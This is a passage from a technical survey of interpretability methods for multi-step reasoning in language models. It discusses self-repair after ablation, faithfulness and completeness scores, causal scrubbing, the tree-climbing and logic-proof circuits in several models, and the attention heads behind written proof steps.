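If $S$ is the set of primary heads and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of a head's effect on the output distribution, the score of head $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\text{ present})$$

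Each head's score is the increase in its effect after ablating the three name movers. A head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.5, while one whose effect stays at 0.8 scores zero. Measuring GPT-2 Small's other 141 heads before and after the ablation takes about 280 evaluations, compared with more than 10,000 for ablating every pair of heads.

Joint removal shows why single ablations miss the backups. In the intact model, the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits.

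| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Gong and colleagues judge each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Single ablation scored 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance, while conditional co-ablation scored 0.94. Even so, only four of conditional co-ablation's top eight heads were documented backups. Its score also depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average AUC was about 0.40.

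They also removed the name movers while holding the eight documented backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't respond. The lead fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response helps preserve the answer.

The advantage over methods that leave the model intact is less clear than the main comparison suggests. Without removing any heads, Gong and colleagues also ranked them by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers, which gave an AUC of 0.93. But in a later removal test, the heads selected this way were a poorer substitute for the documented backups. Evidence from other tasks is weaker still. Across 12 tests, the growth score had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to the repair. In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the primary ones always did more damage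 than removing random heads along with the primary ones. Averaged over model families, however, a gradient method that skipped the initial removal of the primary heads did about as well.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already have a fixed sensitivity to the ablated unit, and that the ablation only reveals this sensitivity. They therefore dispute the idea that backups switch on after an ablation. They test their claim by varying how much of the unit's signal they remove.

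Take a unit with activation $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on a matched partner prompt that calls for the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta = a' - a$ their difference. Setting the unit to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The clean value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. The table gives the doses for two pairs of prompts. For the last column, we assume that these four activations are the whole dataset, so their mean is 2.5.

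| Clean and partner activations | $m$ | $\Delta$ | Dose from setting the unit to zero | Dose from setting it to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 2 | −4 | −1 | +0.25 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | −0.5 |

For the pair 4 and 0, zero ablation is the same as swapping in the partner's value. For the pair 4 and 2, it moves the unit twice as far as a swap would, to a dose outside the natural range of −1 to +1. The same ablation method can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. Mean ablation doesn't solve this problem. In the John and Mary task, setting one of the name movers to its mean gave a dose outside the natural range for 40% of the prompt pairs.

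According to Ahmad and colleagues, the contribution of a later unit $r$ follows a straight line within the natural range:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

$E_r$ is the drop in the right answer's lead when $r$ takes its value from the partner prompt. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, and $\gamma_r$ is its sensitivity to the ablated unit. A unit with negative $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight, and one with positive $\gamma_r$ is called a relay. For example, a counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$ contributes −0.1 in the clean run, +0.2 at the midpoint and +0.5 after a full swap. A researcher who compared only the clean run and the swap might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

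The main experiment used true-or-false questions in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose on these neurons and tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The law also held for seven of the ten later heads they tested in the John and Mary circuit. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were documented backups.

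The 68 slopes show that those units respond, but not that their responses are exactly linear. The half doses lie between the fitted points, so a gently curved response could also pass the test. Beyond a full swap the responses level off, so the law can't predict the effect of a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and they read the verdict at a single token. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that do nothing in a normal run and switch on only after an ablation.

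### Recruitment or release

Gong and colleagues describe self-repair as the recruitment of dormant backups, while Ahmad and colleagues describe it as the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. Some of Gong's results fit Ahmad's account better. When the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the backups' output grew by almost the same amount each time, with no sign of a threshold. The backups also weren't fully dormant in the intact model, where together they added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead. They added 1.68 after the name movers were removed. But "opposition" isn't a good description of the backups either, because they favoured the right answer even in the intact model. Their contribution was just smaller when the name movers' output was larger.

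The two processes can also occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL on the John and Mary task and measured what contributed to the 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the leading name did so less, which accounted for 0.32 logits. The net change in all other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, and rescaling for most of the rest. The 0.51 can't all be attributed to recruitment, because it can include other components that stopped lowering the answer's logit.

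A further test in the Pythia models complicates the dose account. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the backup heads' input but let every other component receive it. The backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so these heads don't simply respond to a signal missing from their own input. A fixed sensitivity could still explain the result if the retrieval heads affect the backup heads through other components. Ahmad and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small, where one head's nonlinear response became almost linear once they also controlled an intermediate head.

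Self-repair may be less of a problem in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model recovered the whole loss, while a 12-billion-parameter one still lost 0.38. The larger model still had active backups, though. In a separate test, its other attention heads restored a net 0.07 logits, but preventing the most responsive ones from changing increased the loss by 0.30.

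These experiments used copying tasks, single facts and true-or-false questions, so it is still unclear how much self-repair affects multi-hop reasoning. Suppose that in the Dallas problem, a head adds 3 logits to Austin's lead, but cutting its edge lowers the lead by only 0.5. If another head now gets the answer from "Dallas", that head explains why the model still answers correctly after the cut, but not how it normally answers. If instead a later component normally reduces Austin's lead and stops doing so after the cut, the model may have no second route for the step. That component also belongs in the circuit for the normal run, since a circuit without it would overstate Austin's lead.

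An analyst could separate these cases by gradually replacing the edge's value vector with the one from the Oakland prompt. A component that contributes nothing at first and starts to support Austin only after a certain point is a recruited backup, whereas one that suppresses Austin from the start and steadily does so less is reducing suppression that already existed.

### When to ablate jointly

Joint ablation is most useful when an analyst is about to claim that the model doesn't need a particular edge. The analyst removes the edge, ranks the remaining components by how much their effects have grown, and then removes the edge and the top-ranked components together. If the model still prefers Austin, the claim is much stronger. If it doesn't, the backup route may have been active all along, as in the OR structures described earlier, or may have become important only after the edge was removed.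 *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats these as different kinds of redundancy. Checking what the backup contributes in an untouched run can help tell them apart.

To estimate what one edge normally contributes, it is better to cut only that edge and run the test twice. The first run holds all later components at their normal values, which gives the edge's direct contribution. The second lets them respond, which gives the net effect of the cut. For a head that delivers an intermediate result, only the suspected backups should be held fixed, because the later components that use the result have to be free to respond.

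Joint ablation also needs controls, because removing enough heads will break almost any answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), masking the heads that were retrieving information at each step led other heads to start retrieving it, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once 20 heads were masked. Greater damage also isn't better evidence that the removed heads were backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight documented backups, GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name 71% of the time. When they instead removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by a gradient method, this fell to 18%, although none of those eight was a documented backup.

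## Testing whether a whole circuit explains the reasoning

Cutting one or a few edges shows whether the model needs them. Calling a particular set of heads and MLPs a circuit is a stronger claim, because it implies that the set produces the answer and that the rest of the model adds little. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the set, or everything inside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

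### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other part is ablated. $M$ stands for the whole model, and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, with every part ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines two scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

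A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so a high value means that the circuit is missing something.

Minimality means that the circuit has no spare parts. The simplest check on a part $v$ is how far faithfulness falls without it. Writing $F$ for faithfulness, this is

$$F(C) - F(C\setminus\{v\})$$

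Suppose someone proposes three heads as the circuit for the Dallas question (the numbers are invented):

| Parts that run normally | Logit difference | On the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +6 | 1 |
| None | −2 | 0 |
| Heads 1, 2 and 3 | +5.2 | 0.90 |
| Everything except heads 1, 2 and 3 | +2 | 0.50 |
| Heads 1 and 2 | +5.2 | 0.90 |
| Heads 1 and 3 | +0.4 | 0.30 |

The circuit's faithfulness is 0.90, but its completeness is 0.50, so half of the preference for Austin remains without the circuit. Leaving out head 2 lowers faithfulness by 0.60, but leaving out head 3 doesn't lower it at all, so the circuit isn't minimal.

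A circuit with good faithfulness and bad completeness probably leaves out a second route to the answer. As Chen and colleagues point out, one input to an OR structure already produces its full effect, so a circuit can omit the other input without losing any faithfulness. Adding the missing route improves completeness but causes trouble for the simple minimality check, because the circuit can now do without either route. A stricter version removes some other set of parts $K$ first and then asks whether $v$ matters:

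$$\max_{K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}}\;\big[F(C\setminus K) - F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))\big]$$

If $K$ contains the first route, removing the second as well breaks the answer, so both count as necessary parts of the circuit. The number of possible sets $K$ doubles with each part added to the circuit, so in practice analysts can try only some of them.

Circuits can score well on both of the main measures. The 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement described earlier also came close to ideal completeness on 40 prompt pairs not used to select the neurons. However, all these scores depend on the type of ablation, and several different circuits can score well.

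They also don't measure what each part does. If an analyst says head 2 carries "Texas" when it carries "Dallas", every number in the table stays the same.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a test that covers these labels too. It treats a hypothesis about a circuit as a statement about which activations an experimenter can swap without changing the model's behaviour. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe the aim as evaluating what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. For the Dallas question, the test could go like this:

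1. State what each part carries. Suppose the claim is that head 2 delivers the state to the final position and nothing else about the city.
2. Find another prompt that is equivalent according to this claim, such as the one about Houston.
3. Replace head 2's output with its output on the Houston prompt. For a part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use its output on any prompt at all.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

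Ordinary patching uses a prompt with a different answer and checks whether the output changes. Scrubbing uses prompts that are equivalent under the hypothesis, so the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct. If head 2 actually carries "Dallas", and later layers use it to look up something specific to that city, the Houston swap should change the output. Geiger (2025) shows that both methods fit into the theory of causal abstraction, which compares a simple causal diagram with the network it is meant to describe.

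Brinkmann and colleagues measure the remaining performance with the model's loss $L$, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same logit. If the model's loss is 0.1, the random loss is 3.1 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 2.7/3.0, or 90%, of the performance. A scrubbed model that assigns high probability to wrong tokens can have a loss above $L_{\text{random}}$, which makes the score negative.

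A vague hypothesis can pass this test too easily. If the hypothesis is that head 2 carries everything in the prompt, the only equivalent prompt is the original, so the swap changes nothing. A head that does nothing also passes every swap. It therefore helps to add a swap that should change the answer, such as one from the Oakland prompt.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues used scrubbing on the six-layer tree model described earlier. The model has one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a 16-node tree and then names a goal and the root, and the model writes out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was 99.7% accurate on 15,000 others.

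Suppose the right path is 1 → 4 → 9 → 12. To choose the first step, the model works backwards from the goal:

1. The head in layer 1 copies each parent node to the position of its child. It also copies the goal, 12, to the final position.
2. The head in layer 2 attends to the edge that leads to 12 and copies its parent, 9, to the final position.
3. The head in layer 3 does the same for 9 and copies 4.
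4. The head in layer 4 does the same for 4 and copies 1. This is the root, so the next node on the path must be 4.

The hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. If so, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node at that height, even if the trees differ elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues found such pairs of trees, replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other, and measured the loss.

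For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. The test is a little lenient because it swapped only one head at a time, and small errors could add up if several heads were swapped together. Some heads also have nothing to climb on short paths. For example, when the root is four edges from the goal, the head in layer 6 doesn't climb, so passing the test there provides little evidence about climbing.

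On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did. But swapping the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the model confidently choose wrong nodes. Those two heads must do something else on long paths, and the rest of the analysis tried to find out what. It covered only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model had trained on shuffled lists.

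### Merging paths and looking one step ahead

When the goal is more than five edges away, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting paths at register tokens, Brinkmann and colleagues' term for positions that hold no other information needed for the task, such as commas. Path merging then joins these paths to the one at the final position. For example, the final position might hold B → C → G, where G is the goal, while a register token holds A → E → B. Both paths contain B, so the final position can copy the second path and get from B to A in one layer.

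A linear probe recovered the stored paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with a score of 0.93 out of 1. The expected paths came from the model's own attention patterns, so the probe mainly confirms that the information arrived where those patterns indicated. Swapping in register tokens from another tree is a better test. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on five-edge paths, and a significant effect on longer ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

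The register tokens don't fully explain the model's choices on long paths. The heads in the last two layers also use a shortcut. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. This affects the possible next nodes as follows:

| Node | Lowered as a child? | Raised as a parent? | Overall |
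|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children of its own | No | Yes | Up |
| Child of the current node, without children | No | No | Unchanged |
| Other node with children | Yes | Yes | Roughly unchanged |
| Other node without children | Yes | No | Down |

The model therefore favours a next node that has children. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since a node without children can't be on the way to it. The guess can still be wrong if both children of the current node have children of their own. So a complete explanation of the model must include the climbing, the merging and the shortcut, along with the path lengths at which each one matters.

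### Fitting several steps into one layer

Path merging requires one vector to hold several nodes without confusing them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, explain how this can work. Suppose a position already holds $b$, and a head copies $a$ to it. The head multiplies what it copies by its value and output matrices, so the position now holds

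$$x = W_O W_V\,a + b$$

If the combined matrix is close to random and the vectors are long, the two terms overlap very little. A later head can then have query and key matrices that pick out $a$ and mostly ignore $b$, so each head's matrix acts as a separate buffer. In the study's main experiment, a three-layer transformer with one head per layer used this mechanism to follow two links in a chain. It answered every test question correctly when the tokens were familiar, and over 82% correctly when one token had never appeared in training.

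If the first layer joins up the links and each later layer follows one, $L$ layers allow $L-1$ steps. Wang and colleagues set the weights of an eight-layer transformer by hand so that it took seven steps this way. But a four-layer transformer they trained took four steps, one more than this rule allows, by carrying out two in the same layer.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, worked out how many reasoning steps a transformer can complete as layers are added. After the first layer, some positions hold one link each. In the second layer, a position can add a neighbouring link to its own and hold two. In the third, it can join two such pairs and hold four. The final position uses these growing pieces, so its number of steps rises from 1 to 1 + 2 = 3 and then to 3 + 4 = 7.

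A position does even better if it can add a piece at both ends. The pieces then grow from 1 link to 3 and then to 9, and the final position reaches 1, 4 and 13 steps. This gives a range for the maximum number of steps $S$:

$$2^{L-1}-1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

| Attention layers | One step per layer after the first | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
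| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |

Where a problem falls in the range depends on the order of its links in the prompt, because a position can only receive information from earlier ones. For a three-layer model to solve a four-step problem, the third link has to come after both the second and the fourth. Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on four-step problems, and it got about 90% right when the links were in such an order and about 20% when they weren't. A three-layer model solved all the three-step problems but only 25.1% of the five-step ones.

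The bounds assume idealised rules for matching links and vectors long enough to keep everything separate. They also require at least $2^{L-1}$ links, which is 32 for six layers, so they don't apply directly to the 15-edge trees. But they are a good reason to test separately whether the circuit performs one reasoning step per layer, rather than assume it.

### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

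*A Implies B* tested a whole circuit in a much larger, pretrained model. The main edit to its logic problem changes the question from C to E. The answer then depends on the rule "D implies E" instead of "A or B implies C", and the model's proof should start with D instead of A.

The researchers patched each head's query, key and value separately to see which responded to this swap. In Gemma-2-9B, they found 13 important heads and sorted them into four families. The last column gives the average attention of one head from each family.

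| Family | Heads | Part that responds to the query swap | Where an example head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | Query | Conclusion of the right rule (over 85%) |
| Rule-moving | 3 | Value | The variable in the question (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | 4 | Query | The sentence with the right fact (about 60%) |
| Decision | 2 | Query | The right answer variable (about 80%) |

The rule-moving heads attend to the same place whichever variable the question names. Only the information they collect there changes, which is why the swap affects their values but not their queries and keys. In the other three families, the swap changes where the heads attend.

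A second edit tests the rule-locating heads more directly by reversing the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers patched only the keys in the rules section, so a head that locates the rule about C should attend to the wrong rule. The largest effects came from the keys of three of the four rule-locating heads and one head outside the circuit. This is good evidence for the role of the rule-locating heads as a group, but it can't isolate individual heads because pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B share the same keys.

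A third edit makes A false and B true, so the proof should start with B. This edit confirmed that two of the fact-processing heads and both decision heads respond to the facts, and it revealed two heads that the circuit leaves out. One, in layer 27, seems to move information about the facts to a later position. The circuit was found using the query swap, which keeps the facts the same, so it isn't surprising that the circuit misses parts that deal with the facts.

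### Is every family equally important?

To test the whole circuit, the researchers let the 13 heads run normally from the queried variable onwards and froze every other attention head at its value from the prompt with the other query. They divided the resulting logit difference by that of the intact model. The 13 heads scored 0.94. The empty circuit, with every head frozen, scored −1.0, because the model then preferred the wrong answer as strongly as it normally prefers the right one.

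A score of 0 on this scale means the model favors neither of the two answers, which is halfway between the empty circuit and the intact model. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts the scores to faithfulness as defined above. The same calculation works for Mistral-7B, where the researchers found a similar circuit.

| Circuit | Gemma-2-9B, original score | Gemma-2-9B, rescaled | Mistral-7B, original score | Mistral-7B, rescaled |
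|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Full | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | 0.02 | −1.02 | −0.01 |
| Without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | 0.59 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.06 | −0.89 | 0.06 |

*A Implies B* concludes that removing any one family of heads makes the circuit's effect almost trivial, and that every family is therefore critical. The rescaled scores support this for the rule-locating and decision heads. But Gemma's circuit keeps about 60% of its effect without the fact-processing heads and about 30% without the rule-moving heads. The fact-processing heads are also the least important family in Mistral.

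The choice of answers probably explains part of this. The score compares A with D, and the rule about C mentions A but not D. A circuit that found the right rule but didn't use the facts could therefore still rank A above D and score well, even if it couldn't distinguish between A and B, which is the step the fact-processing heads are supposed to perform. Repeating the test with the third edit, which changes the right answer from A to B, would show how much the circuit needs those heads.

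### What the test left free

The result for the 13 heads also depends on the MLPs, which the researchers never froze. They reasoned that MLPs don't move information between positions and so belong to the path from one head to the next. Most of the MLPs had effects below 0.1 when patched individually, but dozens of them can still have a large combined effect, and the test can't measure how large.

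The model's processing of the rules and facts was also intact. The two prompts are identical up to the queried variable, so freezing a head at earlier positions changes nothing. The circuit could therefore use whatever the full model had done to encode "A or B implies C" before it reached the question. The 0.97 means that these heads are enough to respond to a change of question once the full model has processed the rules and facts.

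*A Implies B* calls the sufficiency of reasoning circuits a major open problem. Its circuit deliberately includes only parts that respond to the query. Replacing the lower layers' vectors with zeros or averages would remove the rules and facts that the 13 heads work on. That is a fair reason for the narrower test, but the narrower test limits the conclusion to part of the reasoning.

### More parallel processing in the 27B model

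The researchers could only partly analyse Gemma-2-27B because the analysis takes so much compute. The model has the same four families of attention heads, but many of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly, without going through the decision heads. In the 9B model, these heads mostly act through the decision heads and have little direct effect. The larger model therefore seems to do more of its reasoning in parallel.

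It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". If A is true and B is false, "A or B implies C" needs a proof that starts with A, while "A and B implies C" needs one that starts with B. Changing this one word showed that two heads in layer 23 respond strongly to it.

These heads may not be a result of the model's size. The researchers tested the 27B model on both versions of the problem but the 9B model only on the "or" version. If every prompt contains "or", no swap can reveal a head that reads it. A fairer comparison would test the 9B model on both versions and take into account its lower accuracy on "and".

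### Stricter replacements

The advantage of sharing information between two prompts is easiest to see in a model with very simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for 20 simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss.

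One task is to remember the type of a variable. If the code begins with `current = set()`, a later mention of `current` should continue with `.add`. If it begins with `current = ""`, the right continuation is `+=`. Gao and colleagues think that their model solves a version of this in two steps:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of the set or string.
2. A head in layer 6 matches "current" at the end of the code with this stored name and copies the type to the final position.

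If an analyst tests a circuit by giving all the other parts their values from the paired prompt, those parts still carry the variable name, because both prompts in a pair use the same one. The circuit only has to supply the type, so it can score well without the part that handles the name. With mean ablation, the other parts instead take their average values over the training text, which contain no information about "current", so the circuit has to handle the name as well.

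Gao and colleagues found that patching between pairs made it much easier to get good scores but produced less satisfying circuits. The test in *A Implies B* has the same weakness because both prompts contain the same rules and facts.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than mean ablation in two ways. Any two values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and a supposedly irrelevant part must be replaceable with any value it takes during training. Mean ablation can miss a part's effect because it tests only the average value. Suppose a supposedly irrelevant neuron is 2 on half of all texts and 6 on the rest, and a later neuron switches on when the first is above 5. If the first neuron is fixed at its average of 4, the later one never switches on. If it takes its value from a random text, the later one switches on half of the time, which shows that the first neuron matters.

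Gao and colleagues say their own circuits are not fully faithful by these standards. To check whether the exact size of an activation mattered, they allowed each part of a circuit only two values. This often worked, but not on every task. In early experiments, using random values for the parts outside the circuit was also much harder than using averages.

A circuit can fail the stricter test without being wrong. Li and Janson would attribute some of the damage from random values to spoofing, the misleading information that these values insert. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average is much more likely to hurt a circuit than to help it. They also ran the reverse test, which the completeness score formalises, and found that ablating only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, severely damaged task performance.

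Gao and colleagues also tested their circuit for closing brackets by using it to predict a mistake. To tell a nested list from a flat one, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unablated model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

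## Attributing written chain-of-thought steps

A circuit for a single token covers only a small part of a written solution. Suppose a model answers the Dallas question by writing "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." If each word and full stop is one token, this takes 12 forward passes. Each pass receives the words already written as part of its input, and its attention heads can also read the keys and values that every layer computed at earlier positions. Those may contain information that never appeared in the text, so "Austin" doesn't have to depend on the written word "Texas". A head could instead get the state from the vector at "Dallas" in the question.

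An error in one written step can also affect later steps. Ablating a head might make the model write "Dallas is in Oklahoma", and the rest of the solution would follow from that. To measure a head's effect on one decision, experimenters therefore supply the text up to that point (teacher forcing). Letting the model write freely measures the effect on the whole solution, which can be much larger. If a proof takes 12 independent decisions and an ablation lowers the accuracy of each from 95% to 70%, the share of flawless proofs falls from 54% to about 1%.

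The number of edges grows too. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 122,880 attention edges between a 10-token sentence and a later 12-token one. Some researchers treat all of them as one edge between the two sentences, which is easier to test but doesn't identify which heads are involved.

### Which sentences matter, and which heads wrote them

Whether a chain-of-thought sentence affected the answer is a separate question from which attention heads produced the sentence. A model might compute the answer "Austin" before it writes anything about Texas. Deleting the sentence about Texas would then leave the answer unchanged, even though particular heads produced the word "Texas". A sentence can also strongly affect the answer through so many heads that none is important alone.

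In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure a sentence's effect by restarting a reasoning model 100 times from just before the sentence, keeping the runs in which the new sentence means something different, and comparing the final answers. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five hexadecimal digits stands for four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model was heading for 20, the count with that zero included, until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first. Across their problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have more influence than those that carried out a calculation.

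One method for finding links between sentences keeps the text fixed and blocks all later attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. The KL divergence at each later sentence then measures how far the model's predictions have moved. This is attention knockout on a very large set of edges. The blocked sentence may be relevant even when the effect is small, because a later sentence may have restated its result. A large effect may also be indirect, with the information passing through the sentences in between.

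Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, were among the first to look for the attention heads that produce written reasoning steps. They studied Llama 2 7B on problems about invented categories. Several heads wrote the answer in parallel, mostly in the upper half of the network, while heads that moved information between related entities were mostly in the lower half. Llama 2 7B is now several generations old, but later studies have also found that the layers that read the relevant information are lower than those that select what to write.

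### Three decisions in each step of a proof

The most detailed study of the heads behind written steps is by Nguyen and colleagues. Their models write proofs in a fixed format. Suppose the known facts are O and M, the rules include "If O then U" and "If M then N", and the question is whether N is true. For each step, the model picks a known fact as a premise, such as M, and decides whether to add another premise. It then picks a rule by its number, such as the number for "If M then N", writes the conclusion, N, and adds it to its list of known facts.

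To decide which tokens to study, the researchers gave four models correct proofs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each token. Most of the uncertain tokens belonged to three decisions: which premise to select, whether to stop selecting premises, and which rule to apply. The models predicted most other tokens confidently because the format or the previous words left little choice. The task is still hard for these models, with Qwen3-8B getting about 65% of the steps right and Llama 3.1 8B about 50%.

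The researchers then made five kinds of corrupted prompt:

| What they change | How they change it | Decision it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Replace a fact that the proof uses | Which premise |
| Rule conditions | Make the next rule inapplicable, and make an unused rule need the same premise plus another known fact | Whether to stop adding premises |
| Rule content | Move the content of the right rule to a different rule number | Which rule |
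| Selected premise | Replace it with one that triggers a different rule | Which rule |
| Worked examples | Search the facts in a different order, such as depth-first instead of breadth-first | Which premise |

For each corruption, they patched heads in two places. Heads that matter at the changed words are "reading heads", and heads that matter at the token just before the decision are "decision heads". Separating them is useful because a head can affect the choice of rule either by helping to encode the rule's content much earlier or by comparing the rules just before the model writes a number.

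The researchers found few decision heads. In each of five models, from Qwen3-4B to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, they patched the top-ranked 3% of heads for each decision (30 of 1,024 in Llama). On prompt pairs not used for the ranking, this restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60–85% for deciding when to stop. Putting corrupted values into the same heads largely removed the model's original preference. In Llama, patching a single head restored more than 30% of the logit difference for choosing a rule.

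The results were similar when the models wrote their proofs in ordinary English instead of symbols. In the two models the researchers checked, most of the top-ranked heads for choosing premises and rules were also the same in both formats. But the English proofs kept the same sequence of steps, so they don't show that these heads would matter in a proof with a freer structure. The heads that respond to the search order in the worked examples had weaker effects and changed more between formats.

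Reading heads generally had much less influence, except those at the selected premise. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read the same facts and rules, so backup heads can compensate for the loss of a few. Another possible reason is that patching a head's output at a changed word doesn't change the word itself. If a fact changes from Q to K, the embedding of K is still in the residual stream at that position, where later heads can read it.

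Llama makes these decisions in different forward passes, so the layer of a decision head shows only how much processing comes before that decision within its own pass, not the order of the decisions. The main heads for matching rule conditions are in layers 13 and 14, those for choosing rules include heads in layers 17 and 28, and those for choosing premises include heads in layers 18 and 30. The researchers interpret these layers as an internal order that differs from the written one, in which the premise comes before the rule. But the pass that chooses the premise finishes all its layers before the pass that chooses the rule begins.

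### What an arrow between two of these heads means

The researchers also diagram how the heads interact. One arrow goes from head 2 of layer 10 to head 23 of layer 14, and they interpret it as passing on information about rule conditions. To score an arrow, they corrupt the first head in an otherwise clean run and record the second head's resulting output. They then insert only that output into another clean run and measure the effect on the decision.

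Unlike strict path patching, this version lets the other components' outputs change, so an arrow can include routes through an MLP. Nguyen and colleagues say their arrows show causal dependence and shouldn't be read as verified direct paths.

The scores also tend to be higher for arrows that end at influential heads. Suppose completely corrupting head B would remove 5% of the logit difference, and doing the same to head C would remove 30%. If head A controls all of B's relevant output but only a third of C's, and the effects are proportional, the arrow to B scores about 0.05 and the arrow to C about 0.10, even though A's connection to B is stronger. Ranking arrows by score can therefore show which routes matter most to the decision, but not which heads depend on each other most.

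### Removing the heads while the model writes

Patching tests one decision at a time, so to see the effect on a whole proof, the researchers zeroed heads at every token of the prompt and the model's output. For each decision, they zeroed the top five reading heads and top five decision heads, or eight of each in phi-4, which came to about 1% of the model's heads. The table gives the share of correct steps on the researchers' own problems, with seven worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the share of proofs in which every line still had the right format after they zeroed all three groups.

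| Model | Without rule heads | Without stopping heads | Without premise heads | Without all three | Right format, without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 1.2% | 25.4% | 0.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 32.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
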